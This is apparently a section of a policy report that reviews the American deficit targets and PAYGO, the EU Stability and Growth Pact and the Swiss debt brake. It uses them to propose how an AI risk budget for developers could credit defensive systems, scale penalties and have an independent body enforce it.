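A developer under an AI risk budget could ask for its own golden rule, arguing that AI systems that might make a catastrophe less likely should not count against its allowance. Such systems might, for instance, repair software flaws before attackers find them or automate safety research.

There is a strong case for exempting defensive systems from the risk budget. Other companies and the public would share the benefits of such a system, but its risk would count against one developer's allowance. In the illustrative budget, each developer may add 0.02 percentage points of risk a year. A developer that had to choose would probably use its allowance on its most profitable model and drop the safety work, much as ministers cut investment first. The case is in one way stronger than the case for exempting public investment, because a defensive system may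 directly reduce the risk that the budget limits, whereas a new bridge does not pay off government debt.

However, this justifies counting the reduction, not ignoring the risk that the system adds. A system that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and one that automates safety research might speed up work on more dangerous models. Suppose a system adds 0.010 points of risk and removes 0.008. Ten such systems would add a net 0.02 points, the developer's whole allowance for a year, and under a full exemption none of it would appear in the accounts. Germany made the same mistake when it counted gross rather than net investment. Reductions can also wear off as attackers adapt, so regulators would have to reassess them, as accountants write down ageing buildings.

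Someone other than the developer would have to certify the reduction, because the developer would gain from a favourable answer, as the Treasury did when it set the dates of the economic cycle itself. Regulators could appoint an independent examiner whose decisions bind the developer, and set the criteria before anyone applies. The criteria should be based on a system's measured effects rather than its purpose, because a developer could describe almost any capable model as a safety tool.

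The examiner would also have to ask whether the developer would have released the system anyway. Companies can sell cyber defence at a profit, so they need no special encouragement to release many of these systems. If regulators had already counted on a system's benefits when they set the limit, exempting it would free up allowance for another model and could push total risk over the limit. If they had not, total risk might stay within the limit, but the developer's other releases could use up much of the safety gain.

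Alternatively, the developer could receive a credit. All the added risk would count against its allowance at release, and it would regain some of that allowance once the examiner had verified a reduction in risk that would not otherwise have happened. The table applies both approaches to the system described above and assumes that regulators had already allowed for the benefits of any system the developer planned to release anyway.

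| Percentage points | Released only because of the incentive | Planned anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Risk added | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Risk removed | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Charge under a full exemption | 0 | 0 |
| Charge after a verified credit | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The credit has drawbacks. A developer with no allowance left could not release a useful defence, even during an attack. Verifying reductions in risk would also be difficult, because the examiner would have to estimate how many attacks the system had prevented, and some real reductions would earn no credit. Regulators could ease the first problem by reserving part of each allowance, say 0.005 of the 0.02 points, for systems meant to reduce risk. This would keep developers from cutting safety work first, without raising the total.

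Fully exempting systems labelled as risk-reducing would be simpler and faster, but developers would have a strong incentive to apply that label too broadly. The lesson of the golden rules is that an AI risk budget should count these systems toward the limit and give credit only for independently verified net reductions in risk.

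## The United States since 1985: deficit targets revised and then abandoned

In 1985 the United States Congress limited the whole federal deficit, with no exemption for investment, and provided for automatic spending cuts if the deficit was forecast to exceed the limit. This was harsher than the German and British golden rules, which had no automatic penalty. A government that broke one of those rules risked a lawsuit or bad publicity, but no immediate loss of money.

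The federal deficit reached 6% of GDP in 1983 and was still above 5% in 1985. That year Congress had to raise the legal ceiling on federal debt, and Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached their plan for deficit targets to the bill that raised it. President Reagan signed the bill in December.

### How the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act worked

The Act set a maximum deficit for each fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The limit was $171.9 billion for 1986 and fell in steps to zero in 1991. Congress and the President still had to agree each year on which taxes to raise or programmes to cut. If they failed, the penalty was *sequestration*, an across-the-board cancellation of spending.

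The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) sets out the timetable. In August, the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) jointly estimated the next year's deficit. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviewed the estimate and reported how much the President had to cut. The President issued a first order on 1 September, and Congress then had until October to pass its own savings. If it did not pass enough, the President issued the final order on 15 October. Half of the cuts came from defence and half from other programmes, and within each half every unprotected programme lost the same percentage.

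Congress exempted many programmes from the cuts, including Social Security, Medicaid, veterans' pensions and food stamps. Medicare could lose no more than 1% in the first year and 2% in later ones. The Act also had an escape clause for war and recession.

From 1987 to 1990, the forecast deficit could exceed the limit by up to $10 billion without consequences. Above that margin, the President had to cut spending by the entire excess, so a forecast $10.1 billion over the limit led to cuts of $10.1 billion. Gramm later told a Senate committee that he had never wanted to use the penalty and that the aim was "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action".

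In 1987 Congress raised the targets and moved the date for a balanced budget to 1993. The table compares both sets of targets with the actual deficits in CBO's *Budget and Economic Outlook* (2010).

| Fiscal year | 1985 target ($ billion) | 1987 target ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221.2 |
| 1987 | 144.0 | – | 149.7 |
| 1988 | 108.0 | 144.0 | 155.2 |
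| 1989 | 72.0 | 136.0 | 152.6 |
| 1990 | 36.0 | 100.0 | 221.0 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64.0 | 269.2 |
| 1992 | – | 28.0 | 290.3 |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255.1 |

The deficit exceeded the target every year, even after Congress raised the targets. It fell from 5.0% of GDP in 1986 to 2.8% in 1989, and Gramm claimed that the law had worked, but much of the later decline was due to economic growth. By the CBO's figures, the deficit excluding the estimated effect of the business cycle rose from $138 billion in 1987 to $175 billion in 1989.

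### Why the targets failed

In *Bowsher v. Synar*, 478 U.S. 714 (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the Comptroller General could not order the Act's cuts. Congress could remove him from office, and the Constitution does not let Congress keep that power over someone who carries out the law. The cuts were no longer automatic, because Congress would have had to vote for them itself until it repaired the Act in 1987.

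The 1987 law gave the job to the director of the OMB, who works for the President. He had to take account of the CBO's figures and explain any differences, but he made the final estimate. An administration that wanted to avoid cuts now controlled the forecast that triggered them, much as the British Treasury controlled the dates of the economic cycle.

Optimistic forecasts were the easiest way to meet a target. In March 1990, CBO estimated that the President's budget would leave a deficit of $131 billion in 1991 (CBO 1990). The administration's estimate was almost $70 billion lower, close to the $64 billion target. It used more favourable economic assumptions and left out the working capital that a government agency needed to clean up failed savings banks.

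Congress and the President also moved payments between years. Delaying a $3 billion payment by one day from 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year, shifts $3 billion of the deficit into the next year and saves nothing. CBO's *Reducing the Deficit* (1993) lists such delays among the ways around the targets, along with asset sales and faster tax collection. One-off revenue had a similar effect. In August 1986 the official deficit forecast for 1987 was $163.4 billion, well above the $154 billion that would trigger cuts. Government economists said Congress could close the gap with extra revenue from a pending tax reform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1987 Tax Windfall Could Help Meet Gramm-Rudman Target*.

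These methods worked because nobody had to account for the actual deficit after the year ended. The October order used the same economic assumptions as the August forecast, even if the economy had weakened since. If the actual deficit turned out to be higher, the law required no further cuts and, unlike the later Swiss debt brake, did not carry the excess forward. In 1989 the government could claim that the next year's deficit would be near $100 billion, but it turned out to be $221 billion.

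Because the targets kept falling while the deficit did not, the required cuts grew. In October 1990 the OMB estimated a 1991 deficit of $147.3 billion, $83.3 billion above the target. The President would have had to cut 34.7% from defence programmes and 31.6% from other non-exempt programmes. Reischauer (1991), the director of the CBO, called the cuts that the Act eventually required "absurdly large". He also observed that when targets become too hard to meet, "the targets get raised".

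Reischauer still saw some value in the Act. The threat of its cuts helped keep negotiators at work from May to September 1990, and they agreed on nearly $500 billion of savings over five years. But the agreement also ended enforcement of the fixed targets. Reischauer suggested that a future law should require a set amount of deficit reduction each year, perhaps $35 billion to $50 billion, so that the task could not grow with every bad forecast. To enforce it, he proposed an automatic income tax surcharge, which he thought would be a more convincing threat than cuts from which most programmes were fully or partly protected.

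### Limiting decisions instead of the deficit

The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 limited what Congress enacted rather than the resulting deficit. The EU moved in a similar direction in 2024 when it adopted limits on spending growth.

The Act had two main parts. Annual caps applied to discretionary spending, which Congress approves each year and which includes most of the defence budget. A *pay-as-you-go* rule applied to taxes and to mandatory spending, which follows formulas already in law, as Medicare does. Together, the year's new laws in these areas could not increase the deficit. Congress had to offset a $10 billion tax cut by raising other taxes or cutting mandatory programmes, but it did not have to offset a $100 billion fall in tax revenue caused by a recession.

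The penalty was still sequestration, but it was narrower. If Congress exceeded the defence cap, sequestration would cut only defence spending, and only by the amount of the excess. The Act also made timing tricks less useful by covering five years and counting towards the following year any laws passed after a year's final report.

Congress respected the caps at first, and in 1993 it spent less than they allowed. The deficit still rose to $290 billion in 1992, but the CBO attributed almost none of the increase to new laws. The main causes were a weak economy and the rising cost of health programmes, which the Act was not designed to control. The CBO concluded that budget procedures are better at enforcing agreed savings than at forcing politicians to agree on them.

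Congress extended the rules in 1993 and again in 1997. By 1998 the government had a surplus, which reached $236 billion in 2000. How much the rules contributed to this is disputed. The budget balance improved by about $527 billion between 1992 and 2000, and by the CBO's estimates about $211 billion of that, or 40%, was due to the business cycle.

At most part of the other 60% was due to the rules. Discretionary spending fell from 8.6% of GDP to 6.3%, but most of the drop was in defence, which would probably have shrunk after the Cold War even without a cap. Individual income taxes rose from 7.6% of GDP to 10.2%. Pay-as-you-go did not produce that revenue, though it may have stopped Congress from giving it away. The CBO had already found in 1993 that the rule discouraged large tax cuts and new benefits.

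Congress lost interest in the limits once the deficit was gone. The caps did not apply to emergency spending, and Congress and the President decided what counted as an emergency. In 1999 they designated funding for the 2000 census as emergency spending, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Budget Sequesters* notes that lawmakers sometimes used emergency designations to avoid automatic cuts and at other times passed laws to stop cuts that were due.

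Some of the cuts that Congress stopped were small. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* (2001) puts them at $6.8 billion for 2000 and $10.5 billion for 2001. The 2000 cut was about 1% of discretionary spending, and Congress could easily have afforded it in a year with a record surplus. In December 2002, with the government back in deficit, Congress set the pay-as-you-go balances to zero with wide bipartisan support and let the system end.

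### New caps and cleared balances

Congress brought back both parts of the 1990 system. A new pay-as-you-go law took effect in 2010, and the Budget Control Act of 2011 restored the spending caps. That law led in 2013 to the first significant sequestration since 1986, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*. Congress then raised the caps in four budget acts between 2013 and 2019.

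The 2011 law also created a separate annual cut to mandatory spending, which has lasted longer. It was due to end in 2021 (OMB 2025), but the same four budget acts extended it, and it now runs into 2033. Extending the cut let Congress claim future savings while spending more in the current year, which probably helps explain why it survived.

The 2010 pay-as-you-go law has never led to a cut. The OMB keeps two running totals, or scorecards, of what new laws are expected to add to the deficit. One averages the laws' annual cost over five years and the other over ten. If either shows a debit for the coming year when Congress ends its session, the President must order cuts to mandatory programmes.

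Congress has avoided this by leaving costs off the scorecards or clearing the balances. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counted 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 whose costs Congress at least partly excluded, and five that cleared existing balances. Together, these laws removed $12.07 trillion from the five-year scorecard. Some of the exclusions were in the original 2010 law, which exempted emergencies and extensions of certain existing tax cuts.

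In 2021 and 2022 Congress moved the debits into later years, and in December 2024 it set them to zero. After the large tax and spending law of July 2025, Congress cleared the balances again in a government funding bill before cuts were due. Otherwise, that year's new laws would have left a debit of $529 billion and led to cuts of up to $200 billion, according to *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* by CRFB, a budget watchdog. Even the maximum cuts would have covered less than half of the debit, because the PAYGO law exempts many programmes and limits the cut to Medicare to 4%. In January 2026, OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) confirmed that no cuts were necessary, and the scorecards for June 2026 still showed nothing carried over from earlier sessions.

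### Penalties for exceeding an AI risk budget

The simplest penalty in an AI risk budget would be to make any developer that exceeded its allowance halt all training and releases. Regulators would find this hard to impose. Suppose a developer with an annual allowance of 0.020 percentage points used 0.021. A halt could cost it billions of dollars and delay products that many customers were waiting for, even though the excess was smaller than the likely error in the estimate. Regulators would be under pressure to accept a lower estimate or raise the allowance. If the developer expected them to give in, the threat of a halt would not deter it.

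A government is likely to repeal a penalty that is too severe to carry out once it has to impose it, so a halt triggered by any breach is weaker than penalties that grow with the breach. A small excess over the risk budget might lead to a fine, a larger one to a ban on new releases, and only a severe or repeated one to a halt. Regulators could then respond to an ordinary breach without shutting down a company.

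The American record supports this only in part. Congress abandoned the huge cuts of 1990 and 2025, but it also cancelled the small one due in 2000. The people who would have suffered politically from the cuts could also cancel them. An AI regulator would penalise others, not itself, so it should be firmer, but a government that wanted its own companies to lead the world might still overrule it.

The opposing view is that graduated penalties invite small breaches. A developer could decide to take extra risk and pay a modest fine every year. If all five developers in the illustrative budget exceeded their allowances by a tenth every year, they would overshoot the 1% budget for the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Halac and Yared's case for using either the largest available penalty or none also seems to favour severe penalties.

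That result, however, applies to penalties that also hurt the public and that the public will reliably impose. A fine hurts mainly the company, so regulators can match it to the breach. Even the lowest fine would have to exceed what the developer gained from the extra risk, and fines should rise with each repeated breach. Regulators could still order a halt if a developer kept paying the fines and committing breaches, and by then they would have a much stronger case for one.

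## The Stability and Growth Pact, 1997 to 2016: finance ministers judging one another

The American penalties failed partly because Congress could cancel them itself. The European Union (EU) tried to avoid this problem by having governments judge one another. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, finance ministers could fine any euro country that ran too large a deficit and did not correct it.

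Countries that share a currency have a common-pool problem, because heavy borrowing by one government can raise inflation or interest rates in the others. Each government therefore has a reason to want the others to borrow less, and the Pact relied on finance ministers wanting this enough to punish a colleague's country.

### Two limits and the steps to a fine

EU countries may run a deficit of up to 3% of GDP and owe debts of up to 60%. The *excessive deficit procedure* sets out what happens to a country that breaches these limits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines the figures and recommends what to do. The Council of the European Union, where one minister represents each country, then decides.

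The table shows the steps as they stood in 1997. The voting rules come from the EU treaty and the deadlines from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997).

| Decision by finance ministers | Who votes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The deficit is excessive | All EU countries, including the one accused | Three months after the reporting date |
| Confidential advice on correcting it | All except the accused | At the same time |
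| The country has not taken effective action | All except the accused | After the country has had up to four months to act |
| Formal notice to cut the deficit | Euro countries except the accused | One month later |
| A deposit or other sanction | Euro countries except the accused | Two months after the notice |

After the first step, every decision needed two-thirds of the votes, and larger countries had more votes. Ministers holding just over a third could therefore stop the procedure. The Commission could not sue the country over its deficit instead, because the treaty ruled out such lawsuits.

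The penalty began as an interest-free deposit of 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded 3%, up to a maximum of 0.5%. A country with a deficit of 4% would have deposited 0.3% of its GDP, and one with a deficit of 6% would have reached the maximum. Ministers could demand more each year, and after two years they would normally turn the deposit into a fine. Euro countries without excessive deficits would share the money.

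The Pact also had an escape clause. It excused a temporary breach caused by an unusual event outside the government's control or by a severe downturn, which normally meant a fall in GDP of at least 2% in a year.

### November 2003

Germany had been the Pact's main author, but in January 2003 ministers found that its deficit was excessive. They reached the same finding on France in June and told it to correct the deficit by 2004. European Sources Online records that Commission President Romano Prodi called the Pact "stupid" in 2002, and that President Chirac of France asked for "a more political interpretation" of it in July 2003.

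In October the Commission recommended that ministers find France had taken no effective action and give it formal notice. France would get an extra year, until 2005, but would have to cut its structural deficit by 1% of GDP in 2004. Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003) reported that euro ministers put off the decision, with only the Netherlands, Austria and Finland opposed. Before they returned to it, the Commission made nearly identical recommendations for Germany, with a cut of 0.8% of GDP.

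Ministers negotiated until 4:30 in the morning and voted on 25 November. According to Scoop's *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, an American diplomatic cable about the meeting, eight of the 14 countries that could vote supported the finding of no effective action, and six of the 11 eligible euro countries supported formal notice. Each measure had the support of most eligible countries, but neither received two-thirds of the votes. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case but not on their own.

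Ministers then adopted their own text, agreeing to suspend both procedures as long as France and Germany kept a promise to bring their deficits below 3% by 2005. Belgium and Greece, which had supported the Commission's recommendations, also voted for this text and helped it reach a two-thirds majority.

The two plans were close in substance. Both set a deadline of 2005, and the ministers' version reduced the required cut by 0.2% of GDP for each country. The important difference was the formal notice, because a country that failed to comply with one could face sanctions next. A Commission official told the American diplomats that the German delegation could accept many wordings but not that step.

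The Germans also had a reasonable complaint. The Commission had accepted their budget measures in May, and German officials blamed the later deterioration on revised statistics, low inflation and a lower estimate of what the economy could produce. In its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* (2003), the European Central Bank said it "deeply regrets" the outcome.

### The court case and the 2005 reform

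The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice in January 2004. The judgment, *Commission v Council* (2004), gave each side part of what it wanted.

The Commission had asked the judges to annul the ministers' refusal to adopt its recommendations. The judges rejected this claim as inadmissible, reasoning that a vote short of the required majority produces no decision, so there was nothing to annul. The procedure could therefore stop because ministers had failed to agree.

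But the judges annulled the part of the ministers' text that suspended the procedures and changed the earlier advice. The ministers had replaced that advice with promises the two governments had written for themselves, and had moved the deadline without a new recommendation from the Commission. Only euro countries had voted, although changing the advice required a vote of all countries except the accused.

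So ministers could not create their own procedure, but they could block the existing one by doing nothing. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that on fines "it is the council that has the last word". The judges did not decide whether anyone could force ministers to act when a country kept ignoring the ministers' advice.

In June 2005 the Council of the European Union amended the regulation. A downturn could now count as severe if GDP fell at all over a year, rather than by 2%, or if growth stayed very low for a long period. Ministers could also extend a country's deadline for correcting its deficit if it had taken effective action but unexpected events had hurt its economy. The Council later used this provision to move Spain's deadline from 2012 to 2013, then to 2014 and finally to 2016.

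Some of this loosening was sensible, since cutting spending during a slump can deepen it. But under the reform, ministers kept the power to block sanctions, which they had used in 2003.

### Fines that stand unless ministers block them

The EU tried to reduce that power during the euro area's debt crisis with *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). Under *reverse qualified majority voting*, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Before 2011, a fine needed a large majority in favour. The standard fine is 0.2% of GDP.

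One of the two gaps the regulation left was that the new voting method applied to the fine but not to the earlier finding that a country had taken no effective action. Ministers had stopped the procedure at that finding in 2003, so the regulation alone would not have produced a fine then.

The other gap was that the Commission could recommend reducing or cancelling a fine, either because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a "reasoned request" from the country. The regulation did not specify which reasons were sufficient.

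Spain and Portugal used this second route in 2016. In July ministers agreed that neither had taken effective action, which obliged the Commission to propose fines. Spain's standard fine was €2.16 billion, and its government asked for the amount to be reduced to zero.

The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Implementing Decision imposing a fine on Spain* (2016) rejected most of Spain's arguments. The Commission saw no exceptional circumstances, since Spain's economy had grown by 3.2% in 2015, and it judged that low inflation had done little damage to the budget. Ministers had asked Spain to improve its structural budget balance by 3% of GDP over 2013–15, and by one of the Commission's measures the balance had not improved at all.

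The Commission nevertheless recommended cancelling the fine. It cited Spain's earlier reforms, its new promises to reduce the deficit, and hardship, including 26.1% unemployment in 2013. Ministers accepted the recommendation in August and cancelled Portugal's fine too. Portugal's deficit had been 4.4% of GDP when its deadline expired, according to Public Finance Focus' *EU agrees to waive fiscal fines for Spain and Portugal* (2016).

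Reverse voting could not preserve these fines, because it favours whatever the Commission recommends, and the Commission had recommended fines of zero. A minister who wanted to restore the Spanish fine would have needed a qualified majority to amend that recommendation. The 2011 reform had moved the most important decision from the ministers to the Commission, which was also lenient.

### Fines for false figures

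The EU has never fined a country for an excessive deficit, but it has fined two for misreporting their finances, using a separate power in the 2011 regulation.

*Council Decision (EU) 2015/1289* (2015) concerned the Spanish region of Valencia, which had left health spending out of its accounts. *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018) concerned the Austrian state of Salzburg, whose budget office had concealed financial transactions. In both cases, the Commission found that regional bodies had been seriously negligent. It also found that Austria's statistics agency had known of the possible problem for ten months before informing Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

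The starting amount for such a fine is 5% of the misreported sum, which ministers can adjust for the circumstances.

| Case | Reason | Starting amount | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2015 | €1,893 million of spending not reported | €94.65 million | €18.93 million |
| Spain, 2016 | Excessive deficit | €2,162.38 million | 0 |
| Portugal, 2016 | Excessive deficit | 0.2% of GDP | 0 |
| Austria, 2018 | €1,192 million of debt not reported | €59.6 million | €26.82 million |

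The voting rule does not explain why ministers approved the fines for misreporting but cancelled the fines subject to reverse voting. The misreporting fines were harder to pass, because ministers had to vote for them.

The size of the fines probably mattered, since the standard fine for Spain's deficit was more than 100 times the fine for Valencia's accounts. But misreporting cases were also easier to judge. A finance minister can blame a deficit on a recession or low inflation, but whether Valencia had recorded its health spending was a matter of fact. Eurostat can visit a country to check its data, and the European Court of Justice confirmed that it could collect evidence of misreporting on such visits. Valencia's regional auditors had already described the problem publicly, according to a summary published by the European Parliament.

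Ministers also had less to fear from the precedent. Any of them might face a recession, but most could expect their own accounts to be honest, and all needed reliable figures from the others. Blaming a regional office was less awkward than condemning a colleague's budget. Two small fines for negligence do not show that ministers would punish a large country whose government had lied.

### Why ministers spared one another

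A minister who expects to be judged later has a reason to be lenient now. Suppose a minister values fining another country at 1, because it discourages borrowing, and being fined at −5. If supporting a fine today guarantees that the minister's own country will be fined when it breaks the rule, leniency is the better choice whenever the chance of breaking it is above 20%. Italy fits this pattern. Its finance minister, Giulio Tremonti, had supported the Pact's targets only weeks before the 2003 vote, but according to the Scoop cable, Italy expected its own deficit to be near 3% in 2004 and might soon be in Germany's position.

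Large countries also had the advantage of more votes, and in 2003 two of them, France and Germany, had excessive deficits at the same time. German officials privately resented having their case tied to France's, because they thought France had treated the Pact with disdain, but Germany still voted with France. Ministers from smaller countries that had kept to the rules were angry. According to the Mail & Guardian, one told reporters that France and Germany were "shifting part of the burden of their excessive deficits to our economy".

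The penalty was also awkward because a fine adds to the deficit it is meant to punish. Portugal would have had to pay a fine of 0.2% of GDP while trying to reduce a deficit of 4.4%. A deposit does less harm because the country can get it back, but it still takes cash from a government that is short of it.

The Commission was supposed to be more detached than the finance ministers, but by 2016 its reasons for leniency included social hardship and "consolidation fatigue", meaning exhaustion after years of budget cuts. Politicians can legitimately weigh these concerns, but the regulation's definition of exceptional circumstances did not include them. The Commission would also get much of the blame for a fine once its recommendation was likely to become the final decision.

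### The case for publicity and bargaining

Defenders of the Pact can argue that it relied less on fines than on making governments explain their deficits in public and negotiate over them. This may have changed budgets without anyone paying a penalty.

The events of 2003 partly support this view. German finance officials believed they had persuaded France to cut its structural deficit by a further 0.1% of GDP. Germany's finance minister, Hans Eichel, had used the Pact to justify cutting subsidies at home, and he fought the formal notice hard because it would have embarrassed him there. Even the ministers who rejected the Commission's recommendations asked for most of the same cuts. In 2016, after a warning from the Commission, Spain's government ordered 12 regions to reduce their planned spending.

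Publicity works only where voters care about the rule, though. One German official complained that the Pact "means nothing to the French population". Bargaining also tended to postpone the correction, as Spain's successive deadlines show. The Pact may well have made deficits smaller than they would otherwise have been, but it did not reliably bring them under the limit on time.

### Who should judge an AI developer

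If AI developers enforced a risk budget among themselves, they would probably repeat the ministers' mistakes. Suppose the five developers in the illustrative budget each had one vote, except on their own cases, and a penalty required the support of two-thirds of the other four. Any two of those four could then block it. Two developers that had both exceeded their allowances could vote to protect each other, and each would need only one more ally.

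Unlike finance ministers, developers compete for customers, so a developer might vote to punish a rival that had done nothing wrong. This could offset the pressure towards leniency, but it would not make the verdicts more accurate.

The Pact would be a closer precedent if governments reviewed one another's developers. Governments would have less commercial interest in each verdict, but one with a leading AI company might protect it and support other governments that protected theirs. If most of the leading developers were in two or three powerful countries, smaller countries would find it hard to enforce anything against them.

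An independent body should therefore decide whether a developer has exceeded its allowance. Its finding and any penalty should stand unless a large majority of the participating governments overturns them within a fixed time and publishes its reasons. If this rule covered only the penalty, governments could stop the process before it reached one, as ministers did in 2003. The body should be able to correct its own errors, but a waiver for any other reason should require an open vote by governments. If the body could grant waivers at its own discretion, developers and their governments would lobby it for them.

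The main objection is that estimates of catastrophic risk are much less reliable than deficit figures, so an automatic finding could hold back a safe model. That is a reason to allow a quick appeal on the evidence, perhaps to a court, but not to let the developer's rivals or allies decide, since they would face the same uncertainty and have an interest in the result.

Misreporting needs its own penalty, which regulators could apply even when they cannot agree on the total risk. An examiner may be unable to tell whether a release used 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points of the budget, but can more easily establish that a developer left out a failed safety test or understated how many people had access to a model.

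The penalty for a false report must also be large enough to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose the fine for exceeding an allowance is 100, and a developer that hides the excess has a one-in-four chance of being caught and paying the fine plus a penalty for misreporting. That penalty must be more than 300 for hiding the excess to cost more on average than admitting it. The EU's fines for misreporting came to about 1% of the hidden sum in Spain and 2% in Austria, which would be far too little if the fine for the underlying breach were a real threat.

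A heavy penalty for false reports could discourage developers from running tests that might reveal problems, since a developer without results has nothing to conceal. Regulators would therefore have to specify which tests developers must run and treat a missing result as misreporting.

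## The Swiss debt brake since 2003: carrying deviations forward

Switzerland's debt brake has applied to the federal budget since 2003. Officials keep a running record of how far spending has deviated from the limit, and the government has to make up for any accumulated excess in later budgets. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, by contrast, a country that brought its deficit back below 3% of GDP did not have to make up for the years it had exceeded the limit.

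### The debts of the 1990s

Swiss federal debt nearly tripled in nine years and exceeded CHF 100 billion by the end of 1999, according to *The Swiss debt brake* (2013) by the Federal Council, Switzerland's government. The Council blamed much of the increase on a long stagnation and on the cost of shoring up pension funds and state enterprises, but it also found deficits that economic growth alone would not have removed.

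Since 1958, the constitution had called on the government to pay off its accumulated deficit. The provision had little effect because it carried no effective penalty. Swiss institutions also made borrowing easier than taxing. The federal government can raise its most important taxes only by amending the constitution, which requires the approval of voters and of the cantons, Switzerland's 26 member states, but parliament can usually increase spending by a simple majority.

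In June 1998, 70.7% of voters approved a temporary plan to shrink the deficit by 2001. On 2 December 2001, 84.7% approved the debt brake, with a majority in every canton.

### The formula

The brake sets a ceiling on each year's spending:

Spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend output ÷ expected actual output)

Trend output is a smoothed estimate of GDP that leaves out the business cycle. If the economy is below trend and the ratio is 1.02, a government that expects revenue of 80 may spend 81.6 and borrow 1.6. In a boom with a ratio of 0.98, it may spend only 78.4 and must run a surplus of 1.6. For 2027 the ratio is 1.007, which permits a deficit of CHF 653 million, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026).

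The ceiling covers investment, so Switzerland has no golden rule. Extraordinary revenue, such as the proceeds of selling a large asset, does not raise the ceiling. Switzerland therefore cannot use such revenue to comply with its rule, as the American government did to meet its targets in the 1980s.

### The compensation account

A budget relies on forecasts, so officials recalculate the ceiling after the year ends, using actual revenue. They enter the difference between the new ceiling and actual spending in the *compensation account*. Germany later adopted a similar device, called a control account.

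The table continues the example above. It assumes that officials overestimated tax revenue but were right about the economy.

| | Budget | After the year ends |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 80 | 78 |
| Trend output ÷ actual output | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Spending ceiling | 81.6 | 79.56 |
| Spending | 81.6 | 81 |
| Entry in the compensation account | – | −1.44 |

The government spent less than parliament had allowed but still owes 1.44. If a weaker economy had caused the whole loss of revenue, the ratio would have risen too, and the ceiling would have stayed about the same.

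When the account falls below zero, the government has to lower later ceilings until it balances again. The law containing the details, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über den eidgenössischen Finanzhaushalt* (2005), sets no deadline for a small shortfall. If the shortfall exceeds 6% of the past year's spending, the government has three years to remove the part above 6%. With spending of 81, the threshold is 4.86, so a shortfall of 6 would require savings of 1.14 within three years, and the rest could take longer. Parliament must vote on the necessary changes to the law in the same session, and cannot choose smaller total savings than the government proposed. The Federal Audit Office monitors compliance (Gesley, *Switzerland*, 2016).

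A surplus adds a credit to the account but gives the government no right to spend more in a later budget. The Federal Council had proposed using credits to raise later ceilings or pay for tax cuts, but parliament wanted to keep open the option of reducing debt. A credit can still absorb overruns that appear after a year has closed. In 2023 the government exceeded its limit by CHF 0.4 billion, and the account still held a credit of CHF 20.1 billion, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *Debt brake*. With a credit that large, the government faces little immediate danger of a forced correction, although each new budget must still stay within its own ceiling.

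Some credits come more from luck than from spending restraint. The Federal Finance Administration recorded a structural surplus of CHF 1.5 billion for 2016, when negative interest rates had encouraged taxpayers to pay early. Without the early payments and another temporary effect of low interest rates, the federal budget would have been in deficit that year.

### Emergencies and the amortisation account

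Parliament can raise the ceiling for events outside the government's control, such as a natural disaster or severe recession, and for certain accounting reasons. An absolute majority in both chambers must agree, and the extra spending must be at least 0.5% of the ceiling.

Until 2010 the government did not have to offset this extraordinary spending, which left an obvious loophole in the brake. Officials now record it in a separate *amortisation account*, and the government normally has six years to offset a shortfall through savings in the ordinary budget. The six-year period restarts if the shortfall grows by more than 0.5% of the ceiling. Repayment is suspended while the compensation account is negative.

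The pandemic left a shortfall of about CHF 26 billion. According to *Bundesrätlicher Vorschlag zum Abbau der Covid-19-Schulden* (Heidelberger 2025), repaying it within six years would have required savings of CHF 3.7 billion a year, even with extra profits from the central bank. The government and parliament feared that such savings would damage the economy. In 2022 parliament extended the deadline to 2035, or 2039 at the latest if further events outside the government's control make that necessary.

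The lower house also voted at first to cancel half of the shortfall against the credit in the compensation account. Finance minister Ueli Maurer objected that the account contained statistics rather than money, and that combining the two accounts would signal a looser fiscal policy. The upper house rejected the proposal by 28 votes to 16, and the lower house then accepted this decision by 105 to 83. The whole shortfall therefore stayed on record, although Parliament had given the government more time to make it up.

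Meeting even the new deadline will be difficult. The Federal Finance Administration put the end-2024 shortfall at CHF 26.8 billion, so clearing it by 2035 would take about CHF 2.4 billion a year. In 2024 it fell by only CHF 0.4 billion. The ordinary budget produced a structural surplus of CHF 1.3 billion, which now goes to the amortisation account, but new extraordinary spending offset most of it.

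### What happened to the debt

Revenue slumped as the debt brake took effect, exposing a large structural deficit that officials had not expected. To avoid deepening the recession, parliament made an exception, raising the spending ceiling by CHF 3 billion for 2004 and reducing this allowance by CHF 1 billion each year until 2007.

Federal debt then fell from CHF 130 billion in 2005 to CHF 112 billion in 2012. In 2019 it was about CHF 27 billion lower than in 2003, according to the Swiss federal government's *The debt brake*. Debt fell faster as a share of GDP, from 27.5% in 2003 to 19.0% in 2012, because the economy was growing.

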